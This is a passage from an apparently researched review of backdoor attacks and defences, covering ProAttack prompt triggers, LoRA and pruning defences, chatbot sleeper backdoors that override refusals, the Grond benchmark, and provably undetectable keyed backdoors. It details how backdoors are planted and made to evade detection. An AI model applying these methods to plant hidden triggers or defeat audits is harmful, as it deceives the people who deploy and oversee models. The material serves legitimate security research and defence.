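| AG's News, BERT-base | 99.54% (93.55%) | 97.20% (93.34%) | 38.80% (78.39%) |
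| AG's News, BERT-large | 99.03% (93.80%) | 54.78% (92.92%) | 21.15% (79.45%) |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that ProAttack evades both defences. That is true on OLID, but SCPD stopped well over half of the attacks on the other two data sets. SCPD also lowered clean accuracy there by 14 to 16 points, so few companies would accept it. ONION lowered accuracy only slightly, but its effect on AG's News varied greatly between the two sizes of BERT. The comparison also lacks a clean model. Rewriting a text can make a clean model misclassify it too, so the backdoor may not account for all of the remaining ASR.

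The later version added back-translation and fine-pruning. According to Help Net Security, none of the four defences eliminated the attack on every data set. Some lowered the ASR on certain data sets, but either left others largely unaffected or reduced clean accuracy. NTU, where the team works, says in *Sneakier way to induce AI models into giving wrong answers* (2025) that 97% to 100% of the attacks got past the defences in one scenario and 21% to 85% in another.

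All four defences are general. A defender who knew about ProAttack could use a much simpler method and list each prompt in the training set with its labels, which would reveal one prompt that always has the same label. The attacker could respond by using many prompts, but would then have fewer examples of each. A company could also replace every incoming prompt with one of its own, which would remove the trigger without rewriting the text.

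### What "six poisoned samples" means

The claim that six poisoned examples can be enough comes from tests with very small training sets. Zhao and colleagues used 16 examples per class for most data sets. SST-2 has two classes, so its training set had 32 examples, and six are 19% of that set and 38% of the target class. An attacker would have to write only a few texts, but the poisoning rate is far higher than the 0.04% in Checkerboard's test on CIFAR-10.

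With GPT-Neo, a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, six poisoned examples gave an ASR of 96.16% on SST-2, 97.49% on OLID, 97.36% on CoLA (grammatical and ungrammatical sentences) and 95.40% on TREC (types of question). On MR, another set of film reviews, the ASR was 63.79%, although the paper's text lists MR among the data sets above 95%. With BERT-large, six examples gave ASRs between 77.82% and 99.26%.

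The attack also reduced clean accuracy more than Zhao and colleagues suggest. On SST-2, the poisoned models were 7 to 14 points less accurate, depending on the language model, than models trained on the same few examples with a harmless prompt. On some other data sets the poisoned models were more accurate, which is unsurprising with so few examples. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that poisoned models were often more accurate than models trained without a prompt, but the comparison with a harmless prompt is fairer.

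A model that has learned very little can also have a high ASR. About 69% of the sentences in CoLA's public development set are grammatical, so a model that always answered "grammatical" would have a clean accuracy of about 69%, and its ASR would be 100% if "grammatical" were the target class. The poisoned version of XLNet, another language model, had a clean accuracy of 69.13% on CoLA and an ASR of 100%. Measuring the ASR with the harmless prompt would show how much of that 100% was due to the trigger.

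### Choosing which texts to poison

An attacker who can poison only a limited number of texts can also choose them more carefully. Kirci and Gursoy poisoned texts that were hard for a surrogate model to classify. Their best method, Minimum, picks the target-class texts for which the surrogate gives the correct label the lowest probability. Two other methods pick texts for which this probability is just above or just below 50%.

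The experiments covered 48 combinations of four kinds of trigger, three data sets and four types of model. The poisoning rate was 2%, or about 138 of the 6,920 training texts on SST-2. The average attack success rate (ASR) was 42.2% with random choice, 67.7% with Minimum, 55.2% with texts just above 50% and 53.1% with texts just below 50%.

The gain of 25.5 points is probably too high, because some of the models trained on randomly chosen texts seem to have failed. In six combinations, random choice had an ASR of exactly zero. One of those models had a clean accuracy of 49.9% on a task with two classes, and the other five all had exactly 86.0%, as if they had given every text the same answer. Without these six, the gain is about 20 points. The gain also comes almost entirely from BERT and its relatives. On the LSTM, an older type of network, Minimum raised the average ASR only from 58.1%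 to 61.3%.

*Large Language Models Are Better Adversaries* (2023) had already used a clean model to find the examples least associated with the target label and a language model to rewrite them in a particular style. Minimum does not always beat attacks designed for clean labels. On the hate-speech data, its average ASR over the four triggers was lower than the ASR of BITE, which adds natural-looking words that already tend to occur with the target label.

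Kirci and Gursoy did not test any defences, and their method could make the poison easier to find. If a defender ranked the texts by how badly each fitted its label, as Turner and colleagues did with pictures, the texts selected by Minimum would be near the top. Their labels would be correct, but a person reading the ranked texts could still notice that many contained "cf".

### Low-rank fine-tuning as a defence

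Zhao and colleagues propose their own defence against ProAttack, which is to fine-tune the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a weight matrix W. LoRA leaves W as it is and learns a correction made of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r limits how complex the correction can be, and training adjusts r(d + k) numbers instead of dk. For a matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns, training adjusts 16,384 numbers at rank 8, which is 1.6% of the full 1,048,576, and 12.5% at rank 64.

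According to Help Net Security, the reasoning is that linking a trigger to a target class requires changing all of the model's parameters, which LoRA prevents. The report says that LoRA substantially lowered the ASR on several data sets and largely preserved clean accuracy, but it gives no figures. LoRA also worked against two other attacks, BadNet and InSent. Prompt-tuning and VERA, which also train few parameters, had similar results, which suggests that limiting the number of trained parameters matters more than how LoRA does it. The ASR rose again at higher LoRA ranks.

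A low-rank correction can, in principle, contain a backdoor. With r = 1, the correction adds one fixed change to a layer's output, in proportion to how strongly one pattern is present in the layer's input. If the pattern marks the trigger and the change favours the target class, that could be enough for a simple backdoor. In *UniGuardian* (2025), a rank-8 adapter made an eight-billion-parameter model write an apology letter whenever the trigger appeared. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) describes five ways attackers can poison LoRA adapters before sharing them.

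Both works concern attacks that change the answers in the training data, so the model has to learn the trigger to fit them. In a clean-label attack, the model hardly needs the trigger because the labels are already correct, and LoRA's small update may have little capacity left to learn it. This would explain why LoRA can resist ProAttack and still learn other backdoors. A direct test would have to compare clean-label and dirty-label versions of the same trigger at the same rank. Zhao and colleagues designed the defence for clean-label attacks and say that its performance against attacks with false labels needs further study.

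The right rank is also difficult to choose. Zhao told Help Net Security that it depends on the task and needs careful tuning. Defenders do not know the trigger, so they cannot measure the ASR at each rank and can tune only for clean accuracy. If the task benefits from a higher rank, that tuning will weaken the defence.

LoRA may protect a victim who fine-tunes a clean model on poisoned data, but it may not remove a backdoor that is already in the model. In *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), Luong and Chen studied victims who download a poisoned model and fine-tune it on clean data. LoRA was especially bad at removing the backdoor, whereas full fine-tuning can partly overwrite it. They argue that LoRA fails mainly because its changes are much weaker than the original weights and align poorly with the directions that matter for the clean task, while still overlapping with those that respond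 to the trigger. They consider the low rank less important.

Other defences build on LoRA. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) tested one of them, MuScleLoRA, on models that generate text, and found that it lowered the attack success rate but noticeably reduced clean accuracy.

### Pruning the neurons that respond to the trigger

Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, study chatbots instead of classifiers, with backdoors that make the chatbot answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. Their preliminary experiments used three attacks, listed here with their triggers: BadNet ("BadMagic"), VPI ("Discussing OpenAI") and Sleeper ("Current year: 2024"). None is clean-label, because the poisoned examples train the model to give a harmful answer where it should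 refuse.

They then tried pieces of each trigger on two chatbots, Llama-2 and Qwen2.5. The table shows what share of 50 harmful requests the chatbots with the BadNet backdoor answered.

| Phrase added | Llama-2 | Qwen2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BadMagic (the real trigger) | 70% | 50% |
| BadMag | 66% | 38% |
| BadM | 32% | 48% |
| Magic | 36% | 18% |
| gic | 32% | 6% |

Li and colleagues tested pieces of their triggers and conclude that the exact form of the trigger hardly matters, but many of the pieces worked much less well than the whole. The comparison also lacks results for unrelated words and for requests without a trigger. Training a chatbot on harmful answers may weaken its refusals in general, so the 32% success rate for "gic" on Llama-2 may have little to do with the trigger. The Qwen2.5 results are better evidence. On that model, "gic" worked only 6% of the time, so general weakening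 probably cannot explain the 48% for "BadM".

If inexact versions of the trigger also activate the backdoor, a defender does not need to find the exact one. The DeCNIP defence starts with three exclamation marks and swaps in other tokens (words or pieces of words) one at a time. It keeps the swaps that make the chatbot's output for harmful requests more like its output for harmless ones. It then compares each neuron's activity with and without the resulting phrase, and scales down the weights of neurons whose activity differs sharply.

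Li and colleagues report that, on six chatbots, DeCNIP lowered the ASR by more than 95% while changing only 0.1% of the neurons and keeping 97% of normal performance on average. The reduction is relative, so a fall from 70% to 3.5% would count as 95%. DeCNIP's search depends on the chatbot refusing harmful requests unless the trigger is present. A film-review classifier poisoned by ProAttack never refuses anything, so a defender would need a different search to use DeCNIP on it.

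### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The defender needs the original model from which someone fine-tuned the suspect, and about five clean fine-tuned versions of it. The method subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's, leaving a difference ΔW for each matrix. For each token k in the vocabulary, it then calculates

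σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW·x(k)‖

where x(k) is the token's representation when it reaches that layer, measured on the original model, and the average covers the matrices that read it. A token that fine-tuning taught the model to watch for should have a large σ.

The raw values are almost useless, because any fine-tuning of the same model affects many of the same tokens. Two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore converts each value into

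z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the average and standard deviation for that token among the clean versions. The method takes each token's highest z in the early layers and returns the top token that consists of at least three letters. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from 49,152 candidates.

The top candidate was part of the real trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the method before creating these triggers, though some of them later influenced the choice of layers. The models answered questions about capital cities, and the trigger made them agree with a wrong answer suggested by the user. The poisoned training examples contained those wrong answers, so these were not clean-label attacks either.

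Khilar also tried to defeat the method. Freezing the first 13 layers during poisoning, then filling them with either noise or changes from a clean model, reduced the method's success to 0 of 16. With noise, the backdoor's attack success rate stayed at 100%. Adding the method's score to the training loss as a penalty reduced its success to 0 of 2, again without weakening the backdoor. Both tricks require control of training, so an attacker who can only poison the data could not use them.

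The method may therefore suit clean-label data poisoning better than Khilar's adaptive results suggest, but a prompt trigger would be a hard case. Khilar expects the method to work least well on common tokens, and ProAttack's prompts consist of ordinary words. Fine-tuning also trains the model on the harmless prompt, so words from that prompt could rank highly too. A reasonable first test would compare a model poisoned by ProAttack with clean versions that use several different prompts.

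## What happens when many attacks meet many defences?

Researchers usually choose which defences to test their own attacks against, so two attacks that each "survive ten defences" may have survived different ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues compared 12 existing attacks and 17 defences in a paper presented at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security in October 2025. On CIFAR-10, all 12 attacks failed against at least one defence that works on the model's weights, while the paper's own attack, Grond, did much better.

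### How the comparison worked

The main tests used CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18. The default poisoning rate was 5%, or 2,500 pictures, which is half of the target class if the attack is clean-label. Fine-Pruning and BTI-DBF used 2,500 clean pictures, most other defences used 500, and CLP needs none. Smaller tests used GTSRB, with 43 classes of traffic sign, and ImageNet200, with 200 classes of 1,300 photographs each.

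Xu, Liu and colleagues tested only nine of the 17 defences against every attack. All nine try to remove the backdoor. Four prune neurons: Fine-Pruning, ANP, CLP and RNP, which makes the model unlearn clean pictures and then recover, to expose the backdoor neurons. The other five are plain fine-tuning, FT-SAM, I-BAU, FST and BTI-DBF(U), which fine-tunes the model on the triggers that BTI-DBF recovers. Of the remaining eight defences, the five that check a finished model for a backdoor were tested only against Grond, and the other three were tested against Grond and two or three earlier attacks.

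The table summarises the CIFAR-10 results for the nine attacks. The last column counts the defences that left an ASR above 60%, the study's threshold for counting an attack as having resisted.

| Attack | Trigger | ASR, no defence | Mean ASR over nine defences | Lowest ASR | Defences resisted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | Small patch | 100% | 31.6% | 1.06% (ANP) | 2 |
| Blend | Noise mixed into the whole picture | 100% | 52.1% | 0.33% (ANP) | 4 |
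| WaNet | Slight warp | 99.37% | 2.0% | 0.04% (FST) | 0 |
| IAD | Different for each picture | 97.10% | 2.8% | 0.00% (FST) | 0 |
| AdvDoor | Adversarial perturbation | 100% | 51.7% | 1.23% (FT-SAM) | 4 |
| Bpp | Fewer colour levels | 99.93% | 7.8% | 1.00% (FT-SAM) | 0 |
| Label-consistent | Pattern, correct labels | 100% | 29.4% | 0.38% (CLP) | 2 |
| Narcissus | Optimised pattern, correct labels | 99.64% | 73.2% | 23.98% (FT-SAM) | 5 |
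| Adap-Blend | Blended image, with correct labels on some triggered pictures | 99.67% | 47.9% | 1.19% (FST) | 4 |
| SSDT | Varies, and works only for chosen classes | 90.30% | 1.3% | 0.20% (FST) | 0 |
| DFST | Style filter | 100% | 17.8% | 0.00% (FT-SAM) | 1 |
| DFBA | Patch, planted by editing the weights | 100% | 32.6% | 0.03% (Fine-Pruning) | 2 |

### How an attack from 2017 can look robust

Blend dates from 2017 and is not very stealthy, but its attack success rate (ASR) was 99.99% after Fine-Pruning, 99.61% after plain fine-tuning, and 100% after both FST and BTI-DBF(U). Someone who tested only those four defences could have called it robust. However, ANP cut the ASR to 0.33% and lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point. CLP, FT-SAM and I-BAU also each brought the ASR below 9%.

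Some defences are much easier to survive than others. Of the 108 combinations of attack and defence, 24 left an ASR above 60%, and half of those involved Fine-Pruning or plain fine-tuning. Recent papers still rely on these two defences as tests. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), which concerns keyed backdoors, tests its own design against pruning, fine-tuning, fine-pruning, weight clipping, weight noise, Neural Cleanse and SmoothInv, another trigger-inversion method. Its tests do not include FT-SAM, ANP or CLP.

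FT-SAM was the most reliable of the nine defences. It brought the success rate of all twelve attacks below 24%, and clean accuracy fell by less than three points each time. A defender would not have needed to know which of the twelve they were facing. However, FT-SAM hardly affected Checkerboard, which was not among the twelve.

### Mean and minimum

Narcissus was the strongest of the earlier attacks. Five defences left its ASR above 92%, three left it between 49% and 55%, and FT-SAM left it at 23.98%. A defender who picked one of the nine at random would face an average ASR of about 73%. An informed defender would probably have chosen FT-SAM, since it also worked best on average against the other attacks.

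The mean also depends on which defences are included. For Narcissus, it is 84.5% over the four pruning methods and 64.2% over the five fine-tuning methods. Blend's mean of 52% is unrepresentative, because eight of the nine values are below 9% or above 99%.

A low ASR does not always mean the defence has worked. An attacker whose trigger works on 24% of pictures may try again with another picture. The defence may also damage the model. RNP reduced the ASR of Adap-Blend to 1.56%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 92.74% to 78.63%.

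The claim that every earlier attack fails is not quite true on larger pictures. Xu, Liu and colleagues tested eight of the twelve on ImageNet200 against FT-SAM, I-BAU and CLP, and AdvDoor's lowest ASR was 61.31%, just above their threshold. FT-SAM may have been weaker here, because its default settings ruined clean accuracy and they had to shorten its training. They argue that this did no harm, since FT-SAM usually converged quickly on CIFAR-10, but that is weak evidence about a data set with 200 classes and much larger pictures.

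### Why the attacks failed

To find out why attacks with invisible triggers are so easy to remove, Xu, Liu and colleagues measured how each neuron responds to the trigger. They used trigger-activated change (TAC), which is

TAC = average of ‖a(x) − a(T(x))‖ over clean pictures x

where a(x) is the neuron's output for picture x and T adds the trigger. A "neuron" here is a channel, whose output is a small grid of numbers. Suppose the grid has four entries and the trigger changes them from (1, 0, 2, 1) to (1, 0, 5, 5). The differences are 0, 0, 3 and 4, so the length of the change is √(9 + 16) = 5. Averaging this over many pictures gives the neuron's TAC.

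They plotted the TAC values of 512 neurons in the last part of ResNet-18. In the backdoored models, a few neurons had much higher values than the rest, even when the trigger was invisible or the attack was designed to leave no separate cluster in the features. They then removed the highest-TAC neurons from models backdoored with ten of the attacks. For each attack, they found a cut-off at which the ASR was low and clean accuracy was still high.

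This fits the results in the table. WaNet, IAD and Bpp have triggers that are hard to see, but none resisted any of the defences, and they were easier to remove than BadNets, which uses a visible patch.

But only someone who has the trigger can calculate TAC. So the pruning test shows that removable neurons exist, but not that a defender can find them. CLP, which has to search without the trigger, left Narcissus at 97.82% and Adap-Blend at 99.62%. Fine-tuning generally worked better than pruning, and Xu, Liu and colleagues think this is because it can adjust every neuron.

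A strong trigger also raises TAC in a clean model because it changes the image more. To correct for this, Tajalli and colleagues divide each neuron's TAC by its value in a clean model, then multiply by how much the neuron can influence later layers. On CIFAR-10, at a poisoning rate of 5%, this corrected score averaged 16.2 for BadNets, 3.68 for Blend, 2.15 for Narcissus and 1.87 for Grond. The diagnosis still holds for BadNets, but Narcissus scores close to Grond.

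The poisoning rate may explain part of Narcissus's weakness. Tajalli and colleagues found that its highest TAC in the last convolutional layer was 6.23 at a poisoning rate of 5% but only 2.15 at 0.3%, where the ASR was still 98.9%. Grond's value of 2.30 at 0.3% is practically the same, since TAC varied by about 17% when they retrained other attacks with new random seeds. Xu, Liu and colleagues tested Grond at several poisoning rates but reported the earlier attacks against the nine defences only at 5%, so Narcissus might have survived better at a lower rate.

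### Grond

Grond is designed to leave no such group of neurons. Its trigger is a single faint pattern with a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The attacker computes the pattern on a surrogate model so that it pushes any picture towards the target class, then adds it to pictures of that class without changing their labels.

The other half of the attack takes place during training. After each pass through the training data, the attacker finds the neurons most sensitive to changes in the input, using a measure much like CLP's, and replaces their weights with the layer's average. If the backdoor had begun to depend on those neurons, the model has to relearn it with others. After many rounds, the backdoor is spread thinly over the network and no longer depends on anything a pruning defence like CLP would remove.

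Xu, Liu and colleagues then tried to prune Grond with knowledge of the exact trigger. Removing the neurons with the highest TAC also lowered clean accuracy, so no cut-off removed the backdoor while preserving clean accuracy. In a second adaptive test, they added random noise to some of the weights. At the highest setting, clean accuracy fell from 94.16% to 84.30%, but the ASR was 99.74%.

| Data set and poisoning rate | Defences | Mean ASR | Lowest ASR |
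| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 5% | 9 | 92.7% | 80.07% (FT-SAM) |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 9 | 90.2% | 79.17% (FT-SAM) |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5% | 9 | 85.6% | 76.92% (FT-SAM) |
| GTSRB, 1.74% | 3 | 86.4% | 71.84% (FT-SAM) |
| ImageNet200, 0.25% | 3 | 92.2% | 87.75% (I-BAU) |

These minimums are far above those of any earlier attack on CIFAR-10. The model was ResNet-18, except on ImageNet200, where it was InceptionNeXt-Small, a newer convolutional network.

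### Where Grond fails

Grond was much weaker on some other networks. The next table gives its lowest ASR against FT-SAM, I-BAU and FST on CIFAR-10, first with a trigger computed on ResNet-18 and then with one computed on the same type of network as the victim's model.

| Victim's network | Trigger from ResNet-18 | Trigger from the same network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | 14.53% (I-BAU) | 76.51% (I-BAU) |
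| DenseNet121 | 23.88% (FT-SAM) | 16.91% (FT-SAM) |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 71.07% (FT-SAM) | 68.72% (FST) |
| InceptionNeXt-Tiny | 2.17% (FT-SAM) | 90.14% (FT-SAM) |

The right-hand column is the fairer one, because a supply-chain attacker trains the model and can match the trigger to it. Even so, two of the three defences stopped the attack on DenseNet121 by the paper's own 60% threshold. I-BAU reduced the ASR to 54.76%, and FT-SAM reduced it to 16.91%, which is lower than the worst result for Narcissus on ResNet-18. Xu, Liu and colleagues' conclusion that Grond "bypasses most defenses" whatever the network is therefore not true of DenseNet121.

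The attack worked better on larger models. On ResNet101 and four transformers, the ASR never fell below 85% against the three fine-tuning defences tested. For the transformers, the researchers doubled the trigger's budget to 16/255 and changed the spreading step to work on attention heads, the parts that relate one patch of the picture to another. They suggest that backdoors are easier to hide in larger models.

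They also tested a dirty-label version of Grond, which shows what the correct labels contribute. Both versions use the same trigger.

| Poisoning rate | ASR after FT-SAM, correct labels | ASR after FT-SAM, false labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 80.07% | 0.00% |
| 1% | 79.17% | 46.97% |
| 0.5% | 76.92% | 99.04% |

Xu, Liu and colleagues say that the dirty-label version is less robust. The first two rows support this, but at 0.5% the dirty-label version did better. Perhaps many false labels force the model to learn the trigger as something separate from the class, which FT-SAM can then remove, while a few do not. There is only one result for each combination, so the reversal could also be chance.

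### How much comes from controlling the training?

Grond's attacker controls the whole training process, whereas the attackers in BadNets, Blend, Narcissus and several others only alter data. Four of the study's experiments help show how much this difference matters.

AdvDoor used the same trigger and target class as Grond, without the spreading step. FT-SAM reduced AdvDoor's attack success rate to 1.23% on CIFAR-10. This also makes it unlikely that Grond's trigger is just an adversarial perturbation that would fool any model, because the same pattern hardly worked once FT-SAM had removed the backdoor. However, AdvDoor is a dirty-label attack, so it differs from Grond in its labels as well as in the spreading step.

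A cleaner comparison removes only the spreading step from Grond. Without this step, the attack success rate on InceptionNeXt after FT-SAM was 2.37%, compared with 92.02% for the full attack.

They also tried to get the same effect through the data alone. Besides poisoning the target class, they added a smaller number of triggered pictures to the other classes to stop the model from relying too much on the trigger. The best version had an ASR of 90.78% without a defence and 5.84% after CLP. This attempt failed, so it provides no evidence that an attacker who can only poison data could do what Grond does.

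Finally, they added the spreading step to the earlier attacks and tested them against ANP. The step raised every attack's ASR, by a large amount for BadNets, Blend, AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-Blend but only slightly for WaNet, IAD and Bpp. Narcissus with the spreading step would be the natural comparison for Grond, but the study does not report its results against the other eight defences.

Controlling training does little by itself to make a backdoor hard to remove. WaNet, IAD, Bpp, SSDT and DFST also assume an attacker who controls training, and they were among the easiest attacks to remove. Grond's advantage over these five is therefore a fair result. Its advantage over Narcissus comes partly from giving the attacker more access. The comparison with Narcissus was also uneven in other ways. Narcissus's trigger had twice Grond's budget on CIFAR-10, but the study did not strengthen the trigger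 at test time, which Zeng and colleagues normally do.

### Can a defender detect Grond?

The detection results are harder to interpret because the study reports few comparisons. At a poisoning rate of 5%, Neural Cleanse and a related method called Tabor each flagged five of 20 Grond models, and BTI-DBF flagged three. At 0.5%, Neural Cleanse flagged one, Tabor none and BTI-DBF three. Two other trigger-inversion methods, FeatureRE and Unicorn, detected none at any rate. Xu, Liu and colleagues give no matching figures for the earlier attacks, so it is unclear whether Grond is harder to detect. They also give no results for clean models, so the detections could be false alarms.

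Of the two methods that check incoming pictures, Scale-up was little better than guessing at the 5% rate, and IBD-PSC caught no triggered pictures. IBD-PSC's AUROC was 0.57 at 5%, 0.06 at 1% and 0.11 at 0.5%. The last two values are far below chance (0.5), which means the method separated the pictures well but ranked them in the wrong order. Predictions for triggered pictures were evidently less stable than those for clean ones, the opposite of the pattern IBD-PSC relies on. Reversing the rule would give an AUROC of 0.94 at 1% and 0.89 at 0.5%, but it would fail at 5%, so a defender would need to look for both unusually stable and unusually unstable predictions. Xu, Liu and colleagues did not try this.

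Confusion Training, which searches the training set, found 2,499 of Grond's 2,500 poisoned images at the 5% rate and wrongly flagged 671 of the 47,500 clean ones. At 2.5% it found only 115 of 1,250 and wrongly flagged 7,220. The study's highest scores for Grond therefore belong to the 5% version, whose poison is easy to find. That would be a problem for anyone hoping to use Grond's trigger for data poisoning, but it matters little if the victim receives only the finished model. Xu, Liu and colleagues shortened one stage of the defence to save time, so it might have done better at low rates with its full settings.

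### Later tests and larger benchmarks

Two later studies retest some of these attacks. Tajalli and colleagues retrained Grond in 2026 and found it less effective than the original study reported, even before any defence was applied. On CIFAR-10, its ASR was 92.9% at a poisoning rate of 5% and 76.6% at 0.3%, compared with 98.04% and 90.10% in the original study. On CIFAR-100, its ASR was 58.7%, although the attacker had altered 70% of the target class.

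Results for other attacks differed even more between the two studies. Adap-Blend had an ASR of 99.67% in the first and 53.9% in the second, although both studies used the same data set, network and poisoning rate. When Tajalli and colleagues trained WaNet with five random seeds, its ASR ranged from 63.6% to 99.8%. Some of the gaps between attacks in the 2025 comparison are smaller than that range, and its main tables give a single figure for each combination, with no measure of spread.

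The study also tested ten defences against its ten attacks, using CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. It allowed for the data set and for how well each attack worked before any defence was applied. The results of defences that prune or repair the model were most closely related to traces in the weights, and those of defences that examine the features to traces in the features. No single measure predicted the results of all ten defences. This supports the view that leaving little trace in the weights helps Grond against pruning in particular.

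The largest benchmark, *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), concentrates on the defences. It reports more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences, four types of network and five attacks: BadNets, Blended (the same attack as Blend), WaNet, AdvDoor and Narcissus. The data sets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K (more than a million photographs in a thousand classes).

Many defences that worked on small pictures failed on ImageNet-1K, either leaving the backdoor active or reducing clean accuracy to almost nothing. Only Metasift, which selects clean pictures before training, kept the ASR at about 1% or less with a clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. NAD, which fine-tunes a model with guidance from a second one, was among the best defences on MNIST and CIFAR-100 but severely reduced accuracy on ImageNet-1K.

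Narcissus was again hard to remove. On CIFAR-100, the defences that lowered its ASR the most, including Metasift, also reduced clean accuracy to single digits. Trap and Replace gave the most usable compromise, with an ASR of about 22% and clean accuracy of about 53%. It confines the backdoor to one part of the network and then replaces that part. FT-SAM, which had worked best against Narcissus on CIFAR-10, was not among the 16 defences.

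A defence can also fail against a very simple attack. Incompatibility Clustering left BadNets with an attack success rate of 93.8%, so surviving this defence is little evidence that an attack is strong.

Abad and colleagues also surveyed 183 defence papers published between 2018 and 2025. More than 73% used MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet-1K. About 58% considered an attacker who adapts to the defence. The five attacks that these papers tested most often all date from 2021 or earlier, and the papers rarely tested clean-label attacks. A recent clean-label attack may therefore survive many defences partly because their designers never tuned them against similar attacks.

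None of this is an independent re-test of Grond, because two of its designers, Xu and Picek, are also authors of both later studies. Abad and colleagues describe Grond as stealthy in the image, the features and the weights, but they cite the original paper for this and did not test the attack. Newer measurements by Tajalli and colleagues are less favourable. They rank each attack's traces from 0 (smallest) to 1 (largest), and Grond averaged 0.19 in the weights, 0.33 in the features and 0.42 in the images. Yang and colleagues tested SCR on twelve attacks, but Grond was not one of them. The code for Grond is public, as are the backdoored ResNet-18 models from the 2026 study for three of its four data sets, so another group could use them to run the missing tests.

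## What is a keyed backdoor, and what has been proved about it?

Activating a keyed backdoor requires a secret that only the attacker holds, and ideally nobody can work out that secret by studying the model.

The key does different things in different designs. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), the attacker uses it to make valid triggers, altering an input so that it passes the verifier, the rule inside the model that decides whether an input counts as triggered. The key can also be a change to the model, without which no trigger works. Or it can belong to the model's owner, who uses it to unlock a model that is useless to a thief who lacks it. The gate in *DF-LoGiT* (2026), which opens only when several patterns appear together, is not a key in this sense, because the patterns are just a more complicated trigger that anyone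 can copy.

In *Dormant Neural Trojans*, Fu, Kiourti and Li (2022) use a small secret change to the model's weights as the key. They train the model and the change together. The trigger does not work on the delivered model until the attacker applies the change. On CIFAR-10, altering five weights raised the share of triggered pictures assigned to the target class from 8.66% to 98.38%, and clean accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. The attacker must be able to alter the weights after the victim has deployed the model, which is much more access than most backdoor attacks assume.

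The locked model contains little that trigger inversion can detect, but it is not perfectly clean. In tests on 50 locked models trained on handwritten digits, Neural Cleanse identified the target class in 10% of them and Tabor in 14%, while neither flagged any of 50 clean models. Fu and colleagues prove that networks with such a key exist, but they do not prove that the key is hard to find.

### A formal definition of "undetectable"

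Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then sells customers a service that changes a few digits of their application so that the model approves it. The bank can test the model as much as it likes before using it.

Their definition starts from an ordinary training procedure, Train, which produces a model h that sorts inputs into two classes, −1 and +1. A backdoor consists of two algorithms:

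- Backdoor replaces Train. It produces a model h̃ and a secret key.
- Activate takes an input x and the key, and produces an input x′ that is close to x but for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the models that Backdoor produces from those that Train produces. If A is a test that outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor, then

| Pr[A(h) = 1] − Pr[A(h̃) = 1] |

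must be negligible. This means that it shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², or any other fixed power of 1/n as the security parameter n grows. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

With black-box undetectability, the test can only submit inputs and see the outputs, while with white-box undetectability it also sees the full description of the model, including every weight. Checkerboard survived 21 defences, which shows only that those 21 failed against it. A proof of undetectability also covers efficient tests that nobody has invented yet, provided that its mathematical assumption is true.

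Goldwasser and colleagues define a separate property, non-replicability, which means that seeing many triggered inputs does not help an outsider make new ones.

### A digital signature as the trigger

Goldwasser and colleagues first describe a simple version without cryptography. It divides the input's values into n groups and checks whether each group has an odd or even number of non-negative values. The backdoor activates if all n answers match a secret list. With a random list, the chance that a given input matches by accident is 2⁻ⁿ, or less than one in 10³⁰ for n = 100. The attacker can make any input match by flipping the sign of at most one value per group. But anyone who inspects the network can read the list, and someone with enough triggered inputs could also work it out.

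A digital signature solves the second problem. The signer signs messages with a secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with a public key. Knowing the public key or seeing many valid signatures does not help anyone forge a new one.

To use this in a backdoor, the attacker treats each input as three parts: the main content w, a single bit y and a block of bits σ. The backdoored model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y)

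h̃(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ) otherwise

To trigger the backdoor, the attacker leaves w unchanged, sets y to choose the output, signs both with the secret key and writes the signature into σ. If a signature has n bits, at most n + 1 bits of the input change. The attacker can add the backdoor to any existing classifier without seeing its training data.

The two models differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature. Finding such an input without the secret key would require forging a signature, so nobody can detect the backdoor by querying the model. Reading the weights does not help anyone find one either, because they contain only the public key. Trigger inversion would therefore fail to find the attacker's triggers even with full access to the model. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. This is one of the mildest assumptions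 in cryptography.

The verifier may still be visible. It runs beside the original classifier, and in the basic construction Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide it. A defender who recognises it could remove it and keep the original classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to build the verifier as a four-layer network that looks more natural, but they cannot prove that it would go undetected in a white-box test.

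### Hiding the key in random weights

The white-box constructions have no separate verifier. They apply to networks with one hidden layer whose weights are random and stay fixed, so training adjusts only what comes after that layer. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data but tampers with the random numbers.

In one construction, each hidden unit computes

cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

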